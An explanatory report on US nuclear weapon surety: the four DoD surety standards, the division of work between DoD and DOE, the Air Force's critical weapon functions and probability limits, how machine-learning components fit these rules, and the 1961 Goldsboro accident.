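# US nuclear weapon surety standards, critical functions and machine learning

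## What nuclear surety means and the four standards behind it

Nuclear surety is the system of policies, procedures and controls by which the United States tries to keep its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. It exists because a nuclear weapon has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapon must work when the president orders its use, possibly after decades in storage, and it must never work otherwise, even in the event of a fire, a short circuit, a theft or a disobedient crew. Storing a bomb's parts in separate locked buildings makes it very hard to misuse but also slow to use, so a missile that a crew must be able to launch within minutes needs a different kind of protection.

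The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), a public document issued as DoD Instruction 3150.02, sets four surety standards for every US nuclear weapon system. It took effect on 17 December 2024. (Newer Pentagon documents call the department the Department of War.) A nuclear weapon system includes the weapon, the means of delivering it to the target, and the support equipment, facilities, procedures and people involved, so the computers aboard a nuclear-armed bomber are part of the system.

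The standards date from a time of switches, wiring and armed guards, and officials later extended them to ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a certain value. To build a machine-learning component, engineers instead choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The component's behavior then comes from the weights rather than from written rules. There may be thousands or many billions of weights, and an inspector cannot read them line by line like a program. The 2024 instruction does not mention machine-learning components, so readers have to infer its requirements for them from its general wording, which makes the exact definitions more important than usual.

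### Safety, security and control

Safety, security and control address different risks. If a parked aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb accidentally catches fire, the problem is one of safety, because heat, impact or damaged wiring might set the weapon off. The Department of Defense defines safety as the use of engineering and management to protect weapons against the risks in their surroundings, "within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time, and cost." If an armed group cuts through the fence, the problem is one of security, which means protection against theft, loss of custody, sabotage, unauthorized access and other unauthorized actions. If the aircraft's authorized crew try to arm the bomb without an order, neither a fire-resistant casing nor a fence will stop them. This is a problem of control, which means the measures that direct nuclear forces so as to guard against unauthorized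 use, and that keep or regain physical custody of the weapons.

Use control is the part of control that bears most directly on the weapon. It consists of the measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) gives the example of a permissive action link, a coded device in the warhead that keeps the circuits for prearming (the first step in readying the weapon) disabled until someone enters the right code. Another example is the "positive enable system" on intercontinental missiles, which requires a code before launch. A lock that only delays unauthorized use still counts, because it gives guards time to recover the weapon.

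Safety, security and control can conflict. In a fire, for example, crews need to get in quickly, but guards need to check everyone who enters. The manual's use-control arrangements include keeping a critical component in a separate vault until an authorizing message arrives, which makes misuse much harder but also makes it harder to respond promptly. Some warheads have devices that disable critical parts on command or when they detect tampering, and designers have to be sure that these devices do no harm if the disturbance is an accident. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) gave safety priority in such cases, requiring use control to secure the weapon "without the degradation of safety." The 2024 instruction treats the three more evenly, requiring anyone who decides a question about one to consider the effect on the other two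 but leaving the balance to them.

The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads, uses much the same terms as the military but defines some of them differently. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines surety as safety, security and use control. Use control is narrower than the military's "control," which also includes the direction of forces. Safety is wider in one respect, because it includes the scattering of radioactive material as an aerosol, which can happen when the conventional explosive in a warhead goes off without a nuclear detonation. The department also has a separate term, "denial of authorized use," for an unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when ordered. The military covers such acts in its definition of surety, which includes "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the things to avoid.

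The Department of Energy defines use control differently in two orders approved on the same day in August 2026. Its general surety order defines use control as measures that "allow" timely authorized use. *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) uses "ensure" instead, which is a much stronger requirement. This second order also improves on the military's rule about conflicts. Staff must check each control for harm to the other parts of surety and also document the tradeoff at the appropriate level of decision.

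### Who answers for the warhead and who for the delivery system

The Department of Energy is responsible for the warhead or bomb, and the military services are responsible for the aircraft, missile or submarine that delivers it. The department does this work through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and plants. The NNSA's administrator is responsible for the design surety of every weapon delivered to the military. According to the Department of Defense's 2014 manual, the Department of Energy carries out the weapon's safety design, testing and analysis. A joint group then reviews the design against its requirements, the Department of Energy documents the safety certification, and the military accepts the weapon as certified. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments set the design criteria for the delivery system and run their own certification.

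The boundary matters because a warhead needs signals from the aircraft or missile to arm. The manual describes certification of the weapon system as a way to ensure that the equipment imposes no abnormal conditions on the weapon, sends it no unintended signals and does not help anyone send unauthorized ones. The energy department therefore has primary responsibility for a program that runs inside the warhead, and the service for a program in the missile or cockpit, even when both programs handle the same message.

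The military and the Department of Energy share decisions on weapon surety, an arrangement the department calls "dual-agency judgment." The department's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) gives NNSA a voting seat on the military's safety study groups and requires a senior NNSA official to concur or not concur with the safety rules the military proposes for each system. Disputes the two agencies cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body created by Congress, or to its standing and safety committee. The military's study groups can also restrict the use of a weapon or piece of equipment that the Department of Energy has certified, if they think it unsafe in the way the service would use it. Sharing decisions takes longer, but it prevents the people who operate a weapon from waiving the designers' doubts on their own authority.

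### The four standards

In the 2024 wording, the Department of Defense calls for positive measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from any weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, unless the crew is carrying out emergency war orders or acting at the direction of competent authority;
3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
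4. unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, by physical or digital means, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launching or releasing.

The standard on accidents requires that an accident not produce a nuclear yield, whether a bomber crashes or a pilot drops an unarmed bomb to save a failing aircraft. The conventional explosive may still detonate and scatter plutonium, which is grave but does not breach this standard. The 2014 manual gives designers a numerical limit for the worst case. If the explosive detonates from any single point, as it might when a fragment strikes it, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

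The standards on deliberate and inadvertent acts apply much earlier. They cover prearming, arming, launching and releasing, which are the steps that ready a weapon for use or send it on its way. A breach occurs when any of these steps happens wrongly, even if no explosion follows. Which standard applies depends on intention, so an officer who arms a bomb without an order commits a deliberate act. The standard on inadvertent acts covers a technician who throws the wrong switch, or a faulty circuit or program that produces the same result. Software can fall under either standard, since a bug is inadvertent but a change planted by a saboteur is deliberate.

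The exception for "competent authority" is imprecise because the glossary does not define the phrase. The closest it comes is its entry on deliberate unauthorized use, which ties an authorized nuclear detonation to the president, and authorized prearming, arming, launch or release to "proper command authority."

The standard on unauthorized access or action applies at an even earlier stage. Someone who tampers with a launch computer and leaves without arming or launching anything has not yet caused anything the other three standards forbid, but has violated this one because the tampering "may result in" an unauthorized launch.

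Each weapon has a stockpile-to-target sequence, a document that describes the conditions from storage through assembly, testing and transport to delivery on the target. Normal environments are the expected conditions, which the weapon must survive with no loss of reliability. In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, the weapon is not expected to stay fully reliable and may be ruined, but it must stay safe. For work in its own plants, the Department of Energy instead defines an abnormal environment as one that staff do not expect to occur during operations with a nuclear explosive.

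The Department of Defense's manual limits the probability that component malfunctions cause a premature nuclear detonation. For a warhead before launch, the limit is one in a billion over its lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones. The limits are looser when a weapon is closer to its intended use. They are one in ten thousand for a warhead after launch and before the final arming signal, and one in a thousand for a bomb that has received its prearming signal and could endanger its own aircraft. NNSA's 2026 order keeps the first two figures as the agency's position when it negotiates requirements for new or refurbished weapons.

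These figures cover only malfunctions inside the weapon "in the absence of any input signals," apart from specified ones such as monitoring. They assume that the weapon is receiving no outside signal to arm. The manual's safety criteria include no matching number for the chance that a delivery system sends a signal it should not. Software in an aircraft or missile can affect that chance, which reviewers have to judge by other means.

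All four standards are prohibitions, and none requires the weapon to work. That requirement appears in qualifying phrases elsewhere. For example, the department asks for maximum surety "consistent with operational requirements," and it defines use control so that it must allow authorized use. The manual's emergency rules show which requirements take priority when crews cannot meet them all. Crews may deviate from the safety rules in an emergency, and for some systems they may jettison a weapon. Even then, they may not expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order or hand a US weapon to an allied delivery unit until an order permits the transfer.

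### What "positive measures" and "prevent" promise

Positive measures are the design features, safeguards and procedures that the department adopts "expressly for the purpose of" ensuring security, safety and control. On a strict reading, a helpful property qualifies only if someone put it there for that purpose, and an inspector can then ask that person to show that it works. Some positive measures are hardware, such as the coded devices described above and the mechanical barriers inside the warhead. Others are rules about people, such as the requirement that at least two authorized persons be present during operations with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule provides otherwise. Each must know enough to notice when the task is going wrong. The 2024 instruction adds that a person with access to "Sigma 14" information, which concerns the vulnerability of weapons to deliberate unauthorized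 detonation, may not serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

The military standards do not state how many measures are enough. The Department of Defense's manual calls for layers, so that no single failure defeats the whole, and for considering the system as a whole. The Department of Energy has more specific rules for operations in its own plants. For each credible sequence of events leading to an unintended detonation, there must be one positive measure that would interrupt it and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Without a second measure, work can go ahead only if safety is adequate by other means and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security approves. The department's order also ranks the measures. Staff should remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they should engineer a barrier, preferably a passive one. Written procedures rank last. A reviewer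 can check a design more easily against rules like these than against a general call for layers.

The instruction's glossary defines "prevent" as to "minimize the possibility of occurrence," and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance." This is weaker than the ordinary meaning, which is to stop something from happening. In its order, the energy department uses the word in its ordinary sense, but makes prevention a primary goal and acknowledges that nobody can guarantee it. In practice, the standards commit both departments to making certain events very unlikely, and somebody has to decide how unlikely is enough.

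For a military system, that judgment starts with a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which the responsible service convenes for each study and dissolves afterwards. The group compares the system with the four standards and proposes safety rules. It may find a vulnerability and still draft rules that let operations continue, provided that the system is as safe as operational needs allow. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves the rules. An official who declares that a system meets the surety standards is therefore reporting a considered judgment about residual risk, supported by numbers for the warhead's own components and mostly by argument elsewhere. Nobody can rule out a novel component merely because it might fail, but its sponsors also have no fixed threshold to meet.

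### The 2024 change to the fourth standard

The standards changed little for most of their history. When the Department of Defense reissued them, Deborah Rosenblum, then performing the duties of a deputy under secretary, said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that they had not changed in substance since they were developed in 1960. The surviving records are consistent with her statement. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of technical standards, lists versions of the parent directive from February 1984, December 1996 and April 2013. The 1996 text has the same four items under the older name of "safety standards," and the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) repeats them almost word for word as "surety standards."

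Only the fourth standard changed in 2024. The 2013 directive called for measures to "ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons, as governed by" a separate directive on physical protection, but it did not name an event to prevent. The new text specifies what must not happen, uses the same verb as the other standards, and extends to "digital means." Rosenblum's office explained in the same release that the services rely increasingly on digital technology as they replace Cold War systems, which brings vulnerabilities that fences do not address. The glossary defines digital means as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and interfaces, including hardware, firmware and software. The definition also covers "other mechanisms that generate, process, protect, store, or communicate data," and a file of trained weights would seem to fit that description easily.

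However, the new standard's wording doesn't match the glossary. The standard forbids unauthorized access by digital means, but the glossary still defines unauthorized access as "close physical proximity" to nuclear weapons, near enough to tamper with or damage them. Someone who breaks into a launch computer over a network has no such proximity, so "unauthorized access by digital means", taken literally, covers almost nothing. This probably matters little in practice, because the standard also forbids unauthorized *actions*, which the glossary doesn't define and which would include an intrusion. But the standard's coverage of digital threats then depends on that undefined term, and it is unclear whether an outsider who only reads or copies a system's data has taken an action that "may result in" a launch.

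Other edits broaden the policy in some places and narrow it in others. The stockpile-to-target sequence now describes "physical and digital environments," which suggests that an abnormal environment could be a digital one, such as corrupted data on a network. The 2013 directive barred the intentional exposure of weapons to abnormal environments, but the new instruction bars it only for abnormal *physical* environments. The instruction gives no reason, though a plausible one is that testers need to attack the digital parts on purpose. The glossary now also treats a nuclear weapon incident as an intentional act, such as attempted theft or sabotage, and the definition of surety no longer mentions accidents. Read alone, that definition excludes accidents such as a bomber crash. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the standards themselves still begin with accidents.

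### Whether the new standard is in force

The 2024 instruction has probably not changed the surety standards yet, at least formally. Paragraph 1.3 postpones any modification until the department has published implementing rules and the services have revised theirs accordingly. Existing rules stay in effect until both have happened.

A 2014 manual implements the standards across the department. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of current manuals, still showed the January 2014 edition with its fourth set of changes, from May 2021. That edition contains the old standard, including the phrase "adequate security." Nineteen months after the instruction took effect, the department had not replaced the manual, on which the change depends, and a revision by a single service could not bring the new wording into force.

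The Department of the Air Force's revised top-level policy, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, issued on 8 January 2026, does not resolve the difference between the fourth standards in the 2024 instruction and the 2014 manual. It implements both documents but restates neither version of the standard. Its summary of changes lists only updated references and formatting. It defines surety more broadly than the instruction does, restoring accidents to the list and adding hazardous exposure to radioactive materials.

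The delay applies only to the standards. Paragraph 1.3 does not postpone the instruction's new duties for officials on cybersecurity and supply chains. The services, for example, must submit assessments of cyber, supply-chain and "emerging disruptive" threats, which feed into annual reports to the president and Congress. An engineer who builds software for a nuclear system today therefore works under several kinds of digital requirements, but the standard meant to sit above them will not take effect until its manual is issued.

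### From presidential directive to service manual

The chain of documents starts with Presidential Policy Directive 35 of December 2015, which is classified Secret and sets policy for the command and control, safety and security of nuclear weapons. The 2024 instruction draws its policy from that directive and from a classified departmental directive on the same subject. Department-wide rules on particular matters sit below the instruction, and each service's policies and manuals sit below those rules. The instruction leaves it to the services to establish "surety design and evaluation criteria," so the detailed rules for equipment and software are at the bottom of the chain, and the public ones come from the Air Force.

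| Level | Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Presidential Policy Directive 35 (2015) | Command and control, safety and security | Secret |
| Department directive | DoD Directive S-5210.81 (2017) | The same, at department level | Classified |
| Department instruction | DoD Instruction 3150.02 (2024) | Surety program and the four standards | Public |
| Department instruction | DoD Instruction S-3150.07 (2010) | Controlling the use of nuclear weapons | Classified |
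| Department instruction | DoD Instruction S-5200.16 (2019) | Communications security for command and control | Classified |
| Department manual | DoD Manual 3150.02 (2014) | Safety program, studies and numerical criteria | Public |
| Department manual | DoD Manual S-5210.41 (2022) | Weapon security | Classified |
| Service policy | Air Force Policy Directive 91-1 (2026) | Air Force surety program | Public |
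| Service manuals | Air Force design and evaluation manuals | Detailed criteria for equipment and software | Public |

The energy department's orders form a parallel chain under the same presidential directive. They are also public, except for an attachment to the general surety order that sets out how long use-control equipment must resist an unauthorized user. An outside reader can therefore see what the standards are and how the Air Force expects engineers to meet them, but not the top-level policy or most of the rules on use control.

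## The functions that ready a weapon for use

The surety standards forbid prearming, arming, launching and releasing a weapon without authority, but the 2024 instruction defines each only briefly. The U.S. Air Force's design manual, DAFMAN 91-118, gives the detail for Air Force systems. The manual is public, as is the service's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023). It lists six critical functions, which are those that ready a nuclear weapon for use. They are the four in the standards, authorization, which controls whether anyone can use the weapon, and navigation validation, which checks that a guided weapon will reach its authorized target.

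Designers control these functions in two ways. Under the older method, energy control, a function needs a certain kind of energy to operate, and the design keeps that energy away from the weapon until someone deliberately removes the barriers. Under information control, the weapon responds to a coded pattern, and evaluators assume the worst case for how much stray power might reach it. Many deployed systems use information control or a mixture of the two. Computers matter more in those systems because they carry the coded patterns.

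### What each function does

Authorization starts with a code that arrives through the command system. Until then, a device blocks the later steps. Such devices include the permissive action link in many bombs and the enable device in the Minuteman missile. Authorization must be reversible, so the device must let the crew relock the weapon or make it safe at any time before release or launch. The device must also resist bypass and prevent accidental data entry. If someone attacks it, an indicator must come on and stay on until authorized staff reset it.

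Prearming signals to the weapon that the people controlling it want a nuclear detonation. After prearming, arming, launching or releasing the weapon will start the sequence that produces one. In weapons that use information control, the prearm command is a unique signal, a pattern very unlikely to arise by accident. The information needed to form this signal must be physically unavailable to the signal generator until the moment of use, and the system must erase that information after sending the signal. The manual also requires "nuclear consent," a deliberate act that puts both prearming and unlocking the release system under the control of two people. Prearming must be separate from authorization, so that unlocking a weapon does not also prearm it. On an aircraft, the crew must be able to reverse prearming until the weapon is released or launched.

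Launching applies to weapons with rocket motors. Three independent commands control the motor: one arms the ignition system, one makes it safe and one ignites the motor. Arming the ignition system is separate from arming the warhead. An ignition command must have no effect without the arm command. For ground-launched missiles, the absence of an "arm" signal must not count as a "safe" signal, nor the absence of a "safe" signal as an "arm" signal, so that a dead wire can't be mistaken for a command. The crew can reverse the arming of the ignition system, but ignition is irreversible.

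Releasing means separating a bomb or missile from an aircraft, which requires an unlock command and an independent release command. The unlock command acts on a reversible in-flight lock, a mechanical restraint that must hold the weapon even if the release mechanism applies its full force. The lock must close again if it loses unlock power or the crew withdraws consent, and its main failure mode must leave it locked. For guided weapons, the system must also prevent use against anything but authorized targets.

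Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from the fuze, the device that determines the moment of detonation, will operate the firing system. An earlier edition of the design manual, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), describes arming as a prearmed weapon's designed response to sensing the conditions of operational use after launch or release. No person commands this step directly, and its inputs are mostly measurements. The weapon needs a positive indication that it has completely left the aircraft or launch facility, and it must carry a device that senses its environment or trajectory. A guided bomb or air-launched missile also needs a signal confirming good "transfer alignment," the process by which the aircraft sets the weapon's navigation before release. The design must prevent a false alignment signal and any unauthorized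 bypass of the arming system. The manual does not list arming among the operations that must be reversible.

Navigation validation can stop a weapon even after people have properly ordered its use. The system compares the authorized targeting data with the weapon's calculated position and motion. A guided missile must pass this check before guided flight ends or detonation begins. If it can't, it must inhibit a nuclear yield. A guided bomb receives its validation signal after release and before arming, and the guidance unit must withhold the signal if the bomb cannot detonate within the target boundaries. The 1994 edition put a similar check under the heading "Protection of Friendly Territory."

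### From order to detonation

The manual sets conditions for each function and does not lay out a timeline. Put in order, its conditions for a guided bomb on an aircraft with two or more crew members give roughly this sequence:

1. The crew receives an Emergency Action Message, the encrypted message that authorizes nuclear action, and authenticates it.
2. Someone enters the code that operates the permissive action link. On some missions this happens before takeoff.
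3. Two crew members at physically separate controls each give nuclear consent.
4. With consent active, the crew unlocks the in-flight lock, which takes two separate human actions, and commands prearming. The unique signal operates a strong link, a device in the bomb that blocks the energy needed for detonation.
5. The aircraft aligns the bomb's navigation, and the system confirms that the alignment is good.
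6. The aircraft releases the bomb, with consent still present. This is the irreversible step.
7. The bomb detects that it has separated, senses the conditions of flight and receives its navigation validation signal. It then arms.
8. The fuze signal operates the firing system, and the bomb detonates.

The crew can stop the sequence at any point up to the sixth step. If prearm consent is lost, any prearming or release in progress pauses, and release cannot resume until the crew restores consent. On an aircraft that can release several nuclear weapons, a person must take a new action for each target. The system may store that action and release the weapon later only if the crew takes the action after reaching a defined control point or region. If one person is to fly a multi-crew aircraft in combat, someone must set up single-person consent on the ground, because the design must prevent anyone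 from doing so in flight.

For a land-based missile, most of the human steps happen far from the weapon, at a launch control point:

1. Before an order arrives, the weapon system does not hold enough information to generate a launch. The Emergency Action Message changes that.
2. The crew sends the authorization command to the missile.
3. The crew sends the launch command, which is separate from the authorization and uses its own unique signal. Every launch control point must be able to inhibit action if someone issues an unauthorized critical signal.
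4. A unique signal from outside the missile arms the ignition system, and the ignition command lights the motor. This is the irreversible step.
5. Sensors detect the launch and only then let power reach the arming and fuzing system.
6. The missile validates its navigation before guided flight ends.
7. The reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads, separate, and the warheads arm and detonate on the fuze signal.

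Prearming a missile's warhead requires a third unique signal, which must also originate in human intent, meaning the deliberate action of an authorized person. The manual does not specify when this signal reaches the warhead.

Once a bomb has been dropped or a missile launched, nobody can reverse the decision to use it. The weapon must still sense the right environment and pass its navigation check before it can detonate, but these safeguards are automatic.

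The U.S. Air Force's two manuals describe the last point for canceling a missile launch differently. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires the software to cancel earlier commands if the crew withdraws its intent before launch or release, the final irreversible action. It defines launch as activating the rocket motors. The other, the design manual, requires missile prearming to be reversible only until "commitment to launch," which its glossary does not define. If commitment means the start of the countdown, it comes before ignition, and the manuals set different requirements for the time in between. Under the design manual, certifiers are to apply the most stringent criterion that fits, so software designers should assume the later cutoff.

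### No single failure and no two human acts

Two general rules apply to authorization, prearming, arming, launching and releasing. The design must ensure that no single component can cause any of these functions by failing or operating accidentally. It must also ensure that, before authorized nuclear actions begin, no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts can cause any of them.

The rule on components forces designers to use at least two independent barriers. If each of two devices has a one in a thousand chance of failing dangerously over its life, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other device, such as a shared power supply, the chance rises to about one in 90,000. This is why the manual so often calls for commands that are "separate and independent." Two software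 routines on the same processor can fail together, even if a diagram shows them as two barriers.

The rule on people is stricter, since two mistakes or two disobedient people must not be enough. The rule exempts authorized actions, so it is consistent with the launch procedure, in which two people acting together launch a missile. Before an order, even a cooperating crew lacks information that comes with it, and after a valid order their acts are authorized. The 1994 edition was more explicit on both points. It said that the launch crew must not have the necessary code until they receive launch authority, and that at least two people must then actively cooperate. It also told designers to minimize the number of places where human action could degrade safety.

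Revisions have made the rules on components and crews a little less clear. The 1994 rule on components was absolute while it was in force. The current one ends "as outlined in Table 3.1," a table of probabilities, so it could be read as a numerical limit. A safer reading is that designers must meet both the rule and the probability limit, because a design can achieve a low probability with one very reliable part. The September 2023 memorandum also changed a rule about crews. The earlier text barred any one operator from transmitting the authorization "or" launch command, and the memorandum replaced "or" with "and." Taken literally, the new wording only stops one person from sending both. The memorandum gives no reason for the change, and it was set to expire after a year unless the Air Force incorporated it into the manual. The general rule against two unauthorized acts applies either way.

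### How unlikely each accident must be

The Department of Defense's one-in-a-billion limit for a warhead assumes that no outside signal is telling the weapon to arm. The U.S. Air Force design manual supplies limits for the other side of the connection, where the aircraft or missile might send such a signal by mistake. Its Table 3.1 covers faults and failures in the weapon system:

| Function | Event | Probability must be below | Unit and conditions |
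|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | None | No figure | See below |
| Prearming | Inadvertent transmission of the prearm command | 1 in 10⁶ | Per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime, normal environments |
| Arming | Failure of the arming and fuzing system after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10⁴ | Per prearmed weapon, normal environments; for intercontinental missiles, after launch but before release of the reentry vehicles |
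| Launching | Accidental ignition of the motor | 1 in 10⁷ | Per missile over the system's lifetime, normal environments |
| Launching | Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 10¹² | Per missile over the system's lifetime, normal environments, with the system fully assembled |
| Releasing | Inadvertent release or jettison with the release system locked | 1 in 10⁶ | Per weapon station over the system's lifetime, normal environments |
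| Releasing | Inadvertent release or jettison with the release system unlocked | 1 in 10³ | Per unlocking event, normal environments |
| Navigation validation | False signal that transfer alignment or navigation is good | 1 in 10³ | Per missile |
| Not a critical function | Inadvertent power or message signals to the warhead or bomb, other than the prearm command | 1 in 10⁴ | Per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime, normal environments |

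The manual does not explain why the figures differ, but the pattern suggests that they depend on how bad the event is and how many barriers remain. The two launch figures are the clearest example. In an accidental ignition, the motor fires without a launch sequence. This limit does not cover burning or an explosion that does not propel the missile. In an inadvertent programmed launch, the missile enters its countdown by mistake and flies to a predetermined target, and the limit is 100,000 times stricter. If each of 400 missiles just met its limits, the chance of at least one accidental ignition over the system's lifetime would be about one in 25,000, and the chance of at least one inadvertent programmed launch would be about one in 2.5 billion. No test program could observe events that rare, so designers have to calculate their probability from the barriers that prevent them.

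The limit on accidental release becomes a thousand times looser when the crew opens the lock, because only one of the two barriers remains. The looser limit also covers a single unlocking instead of a lifetime. An aircraft that just met it and unlocked its release system 100 times would have almost a one in ten chance of dropping a weapon by mistake, so the limit is tolerable only if crews rarely unlock. Releases caused by the aircraft breaking up do not count toward either limit.

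A false "good" signal from navigation validation, the last check on where a weapon detonates, does harm only when the weapon is also off course, so a limit of one in a thousand is less loose than it may seem. If one missile in 50 went astray, and the check failed independently one time in a thousand, about one missile in 50,000 would both go astray and pass. A designer would have to show that the failures are independent, since the same faulty sensor could send a missile off course and hide the error. This limit also applies to weapons already ordered into use, whereas most of the other limits protect weapons in peacetime.

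The limit on stray prearm signals is stricter than the limit on other stray signals because the prearm command is the signal that indicates human intent. The limit on arming applies only to a weapon that has received that command.

Almost all of the limits apply in normal environments. For fires, crashes and other credible abnormal environments, the Air Force sets no figure for the delivery system and requires only "positive safety features." A separate table gives the limits on nuclear yield from the weapon itself. The manual also requires all certified equipment that interfaces with a critical function to show compliance with Table 3.1, although the probabilities in that table are for the weapon system as a whole. If ten pieces of equipment could each send a false prearm command and each just met the one-in-a-million limit, the overall probability for the aircraft would be about ten times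 the limit. Designers presumably divide the overall limit among the parts, but the manual gives no method for this.

The table gives no figure for authorization, but a note tells evaluators how to treat it. For aircraft, they must assume that the authorization device has already been activated, so the system must meet every other limit without relying on it. This is prudent because a crew may enter the code long before using the weapon. For a ground-launched missile, evaluators may count the device toward meeting the limits if the user accepts that nobody will activate it until immediately before use.

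A deeper reason is probably that the table deals with faults, while authorization mainly guards against people acting on purpose. The Air Force has numerical standards for that danger but does not publish them. The design manual requires protection for launch and authorization codes to meet the standards for "Unauthorized Launch," which means a deliberate launch or release before an emergency war order, and refers readers to the Air Force Safety Center for the numbers. According to the 1994 edition, these standards cover both outside parties and "cognizant agents," presumably insiders. An outside reader can therefore check a design against the limits for accidents but not those for deliberate misuse.

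### The unclear status of targeting

The U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) listed targeting as a critical function, in the place that navigation validation now occupies. The design manual of that year limited the function to ground-launched missiles and defined it broadly as preparing, processing and transmitting the data that guide a missile and set its fuze. Designs had to prevent errors in that work and any accidental or unauthorized change to the data.

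The current design manual has no separate entry for targeting. The 1994 limit for targeting was a one-in-a-thousand chance per missile of a false "good guidance signal," and today's limit for navigation validation is the same for much the same event. All the other probabilities in the 1994 table are also unchanged. Even in 1994, then, the targeting limit applied only to the final check on the missile's course, and no published limit covered a mistake in the targeting data. The new name fits what the Air Force was measuring, but the change also removed the manual's explicit requirement to protect the data.

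Traces of the old function remain in the current manual. Its glossary defines "critical" to include the targeting of a ground-launched system, and its section on probabilities mentions "erroneous targeting." The U.S. Air Force software manual goes further by covering any software that handles data to "Target" or "Monitor" a weapon, as well as data for the familiar functions. It also protects targeting data as a Critical Signal, its term for an action or message that helps activate a critical function or disable one for safety.

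| Function | 1994 Air Force list | Current design manual | Software manual's Critical Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prearming | Yes | Yes | Yes, with prearm consent |
| Launching | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ground-launched weapons |
| Releasing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeting | Yes | No separate entry | Targeting data, under navigation validation |
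| Navigation validation | No separate entry | Yes | Yes |
| Making the weapon safe | No | No separate entry | Yes, as the Safing Command |
| Monitoring | No | No | No, but the manual applies to the software |

The mismatch seems to be inherited rather than deliberate. The U.S. Air Force design manual of 1994 had a section on software that handled data to "monitor, target, prearm, arm, launch, release, or authorize" the use of a weapon. The current software manual lists the same seven verbs in a different order and adds making a weapon safe. Its drafters apparently kept the old list after the design manual had dropped targeting.

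Including monitoring makes sense even though monitoring does not ready a weapon for use. Crews depend on displays to know whether a weapon is safe, and the design manual requires the system to report any change in that state. A wrong display could lead people to handle a prearmed weapon as if it were safe.

The case for treating targeting data as critical is stronger. Navigation validation compares the weapon's course with the authorized data, so it can't detect an error in the data themselves. A missile with the wrong coordinates would pass the check by flying accurately to the wrong place. The four surety standards do not mention the target, so they would not clearly cover that event either. The main published protection for targeting data is therefore the software manual. In June 2025 the Air Force Safety Center was rewriting the manual and expected to publish it later that year, according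 to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

The manual's existing text makes one large exception, for software that plans aircraft missions. This software does not need nuclear safety design certification, the Air Force Safety Center's finding that a design meets the safety criteria. According to the manual, an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. A program could thus work out the coordinates for a bomb without nuclear certification, as long as a person enters them.

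## The barriers inside the weapon that do not depend on software

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of almost four megatons, fell from it. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but one went through nearly all the steps that follow a deliberate drop. Partly because of this accident, the last barriers in a US warhead are now physical devices, which must block a detonation even if the aircraft, its wiring and its computers all do the wrong thing.

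### What happened at Goldsboro

The aircraft's right wing failed, and the bombs separated from it somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down by parachute and landed almost intact. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a historian's account of the accident, quotes a 1987 safety review from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on warhead safety. According to the review, the breakup twisted the bomb bay enough to pull out a pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. Falling out of the bay then switched on the bomb's internal power. Pressure switches registered the descent, the parachute opened, a timer ran, the batteries came on, and at impact a crush switch sent the firing signal. The signal had no effect because the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on "safe."

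The other bomb fell without a working parachute and broke apart. Sandia's analysts examined its parts within weeks, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes their findings. The timer had never started the high-voltage battery. The impact had turned the switch's indicator to "armed," but had also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate. This bomb was therefore not close to a nuclear explosion. Official accounts disagree about whether its conventional explosive detonated. According to the 1987 review, it did so on impact, but the Department of Defense's unclassified summary, reprinted in Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), states that no explosion occurred.

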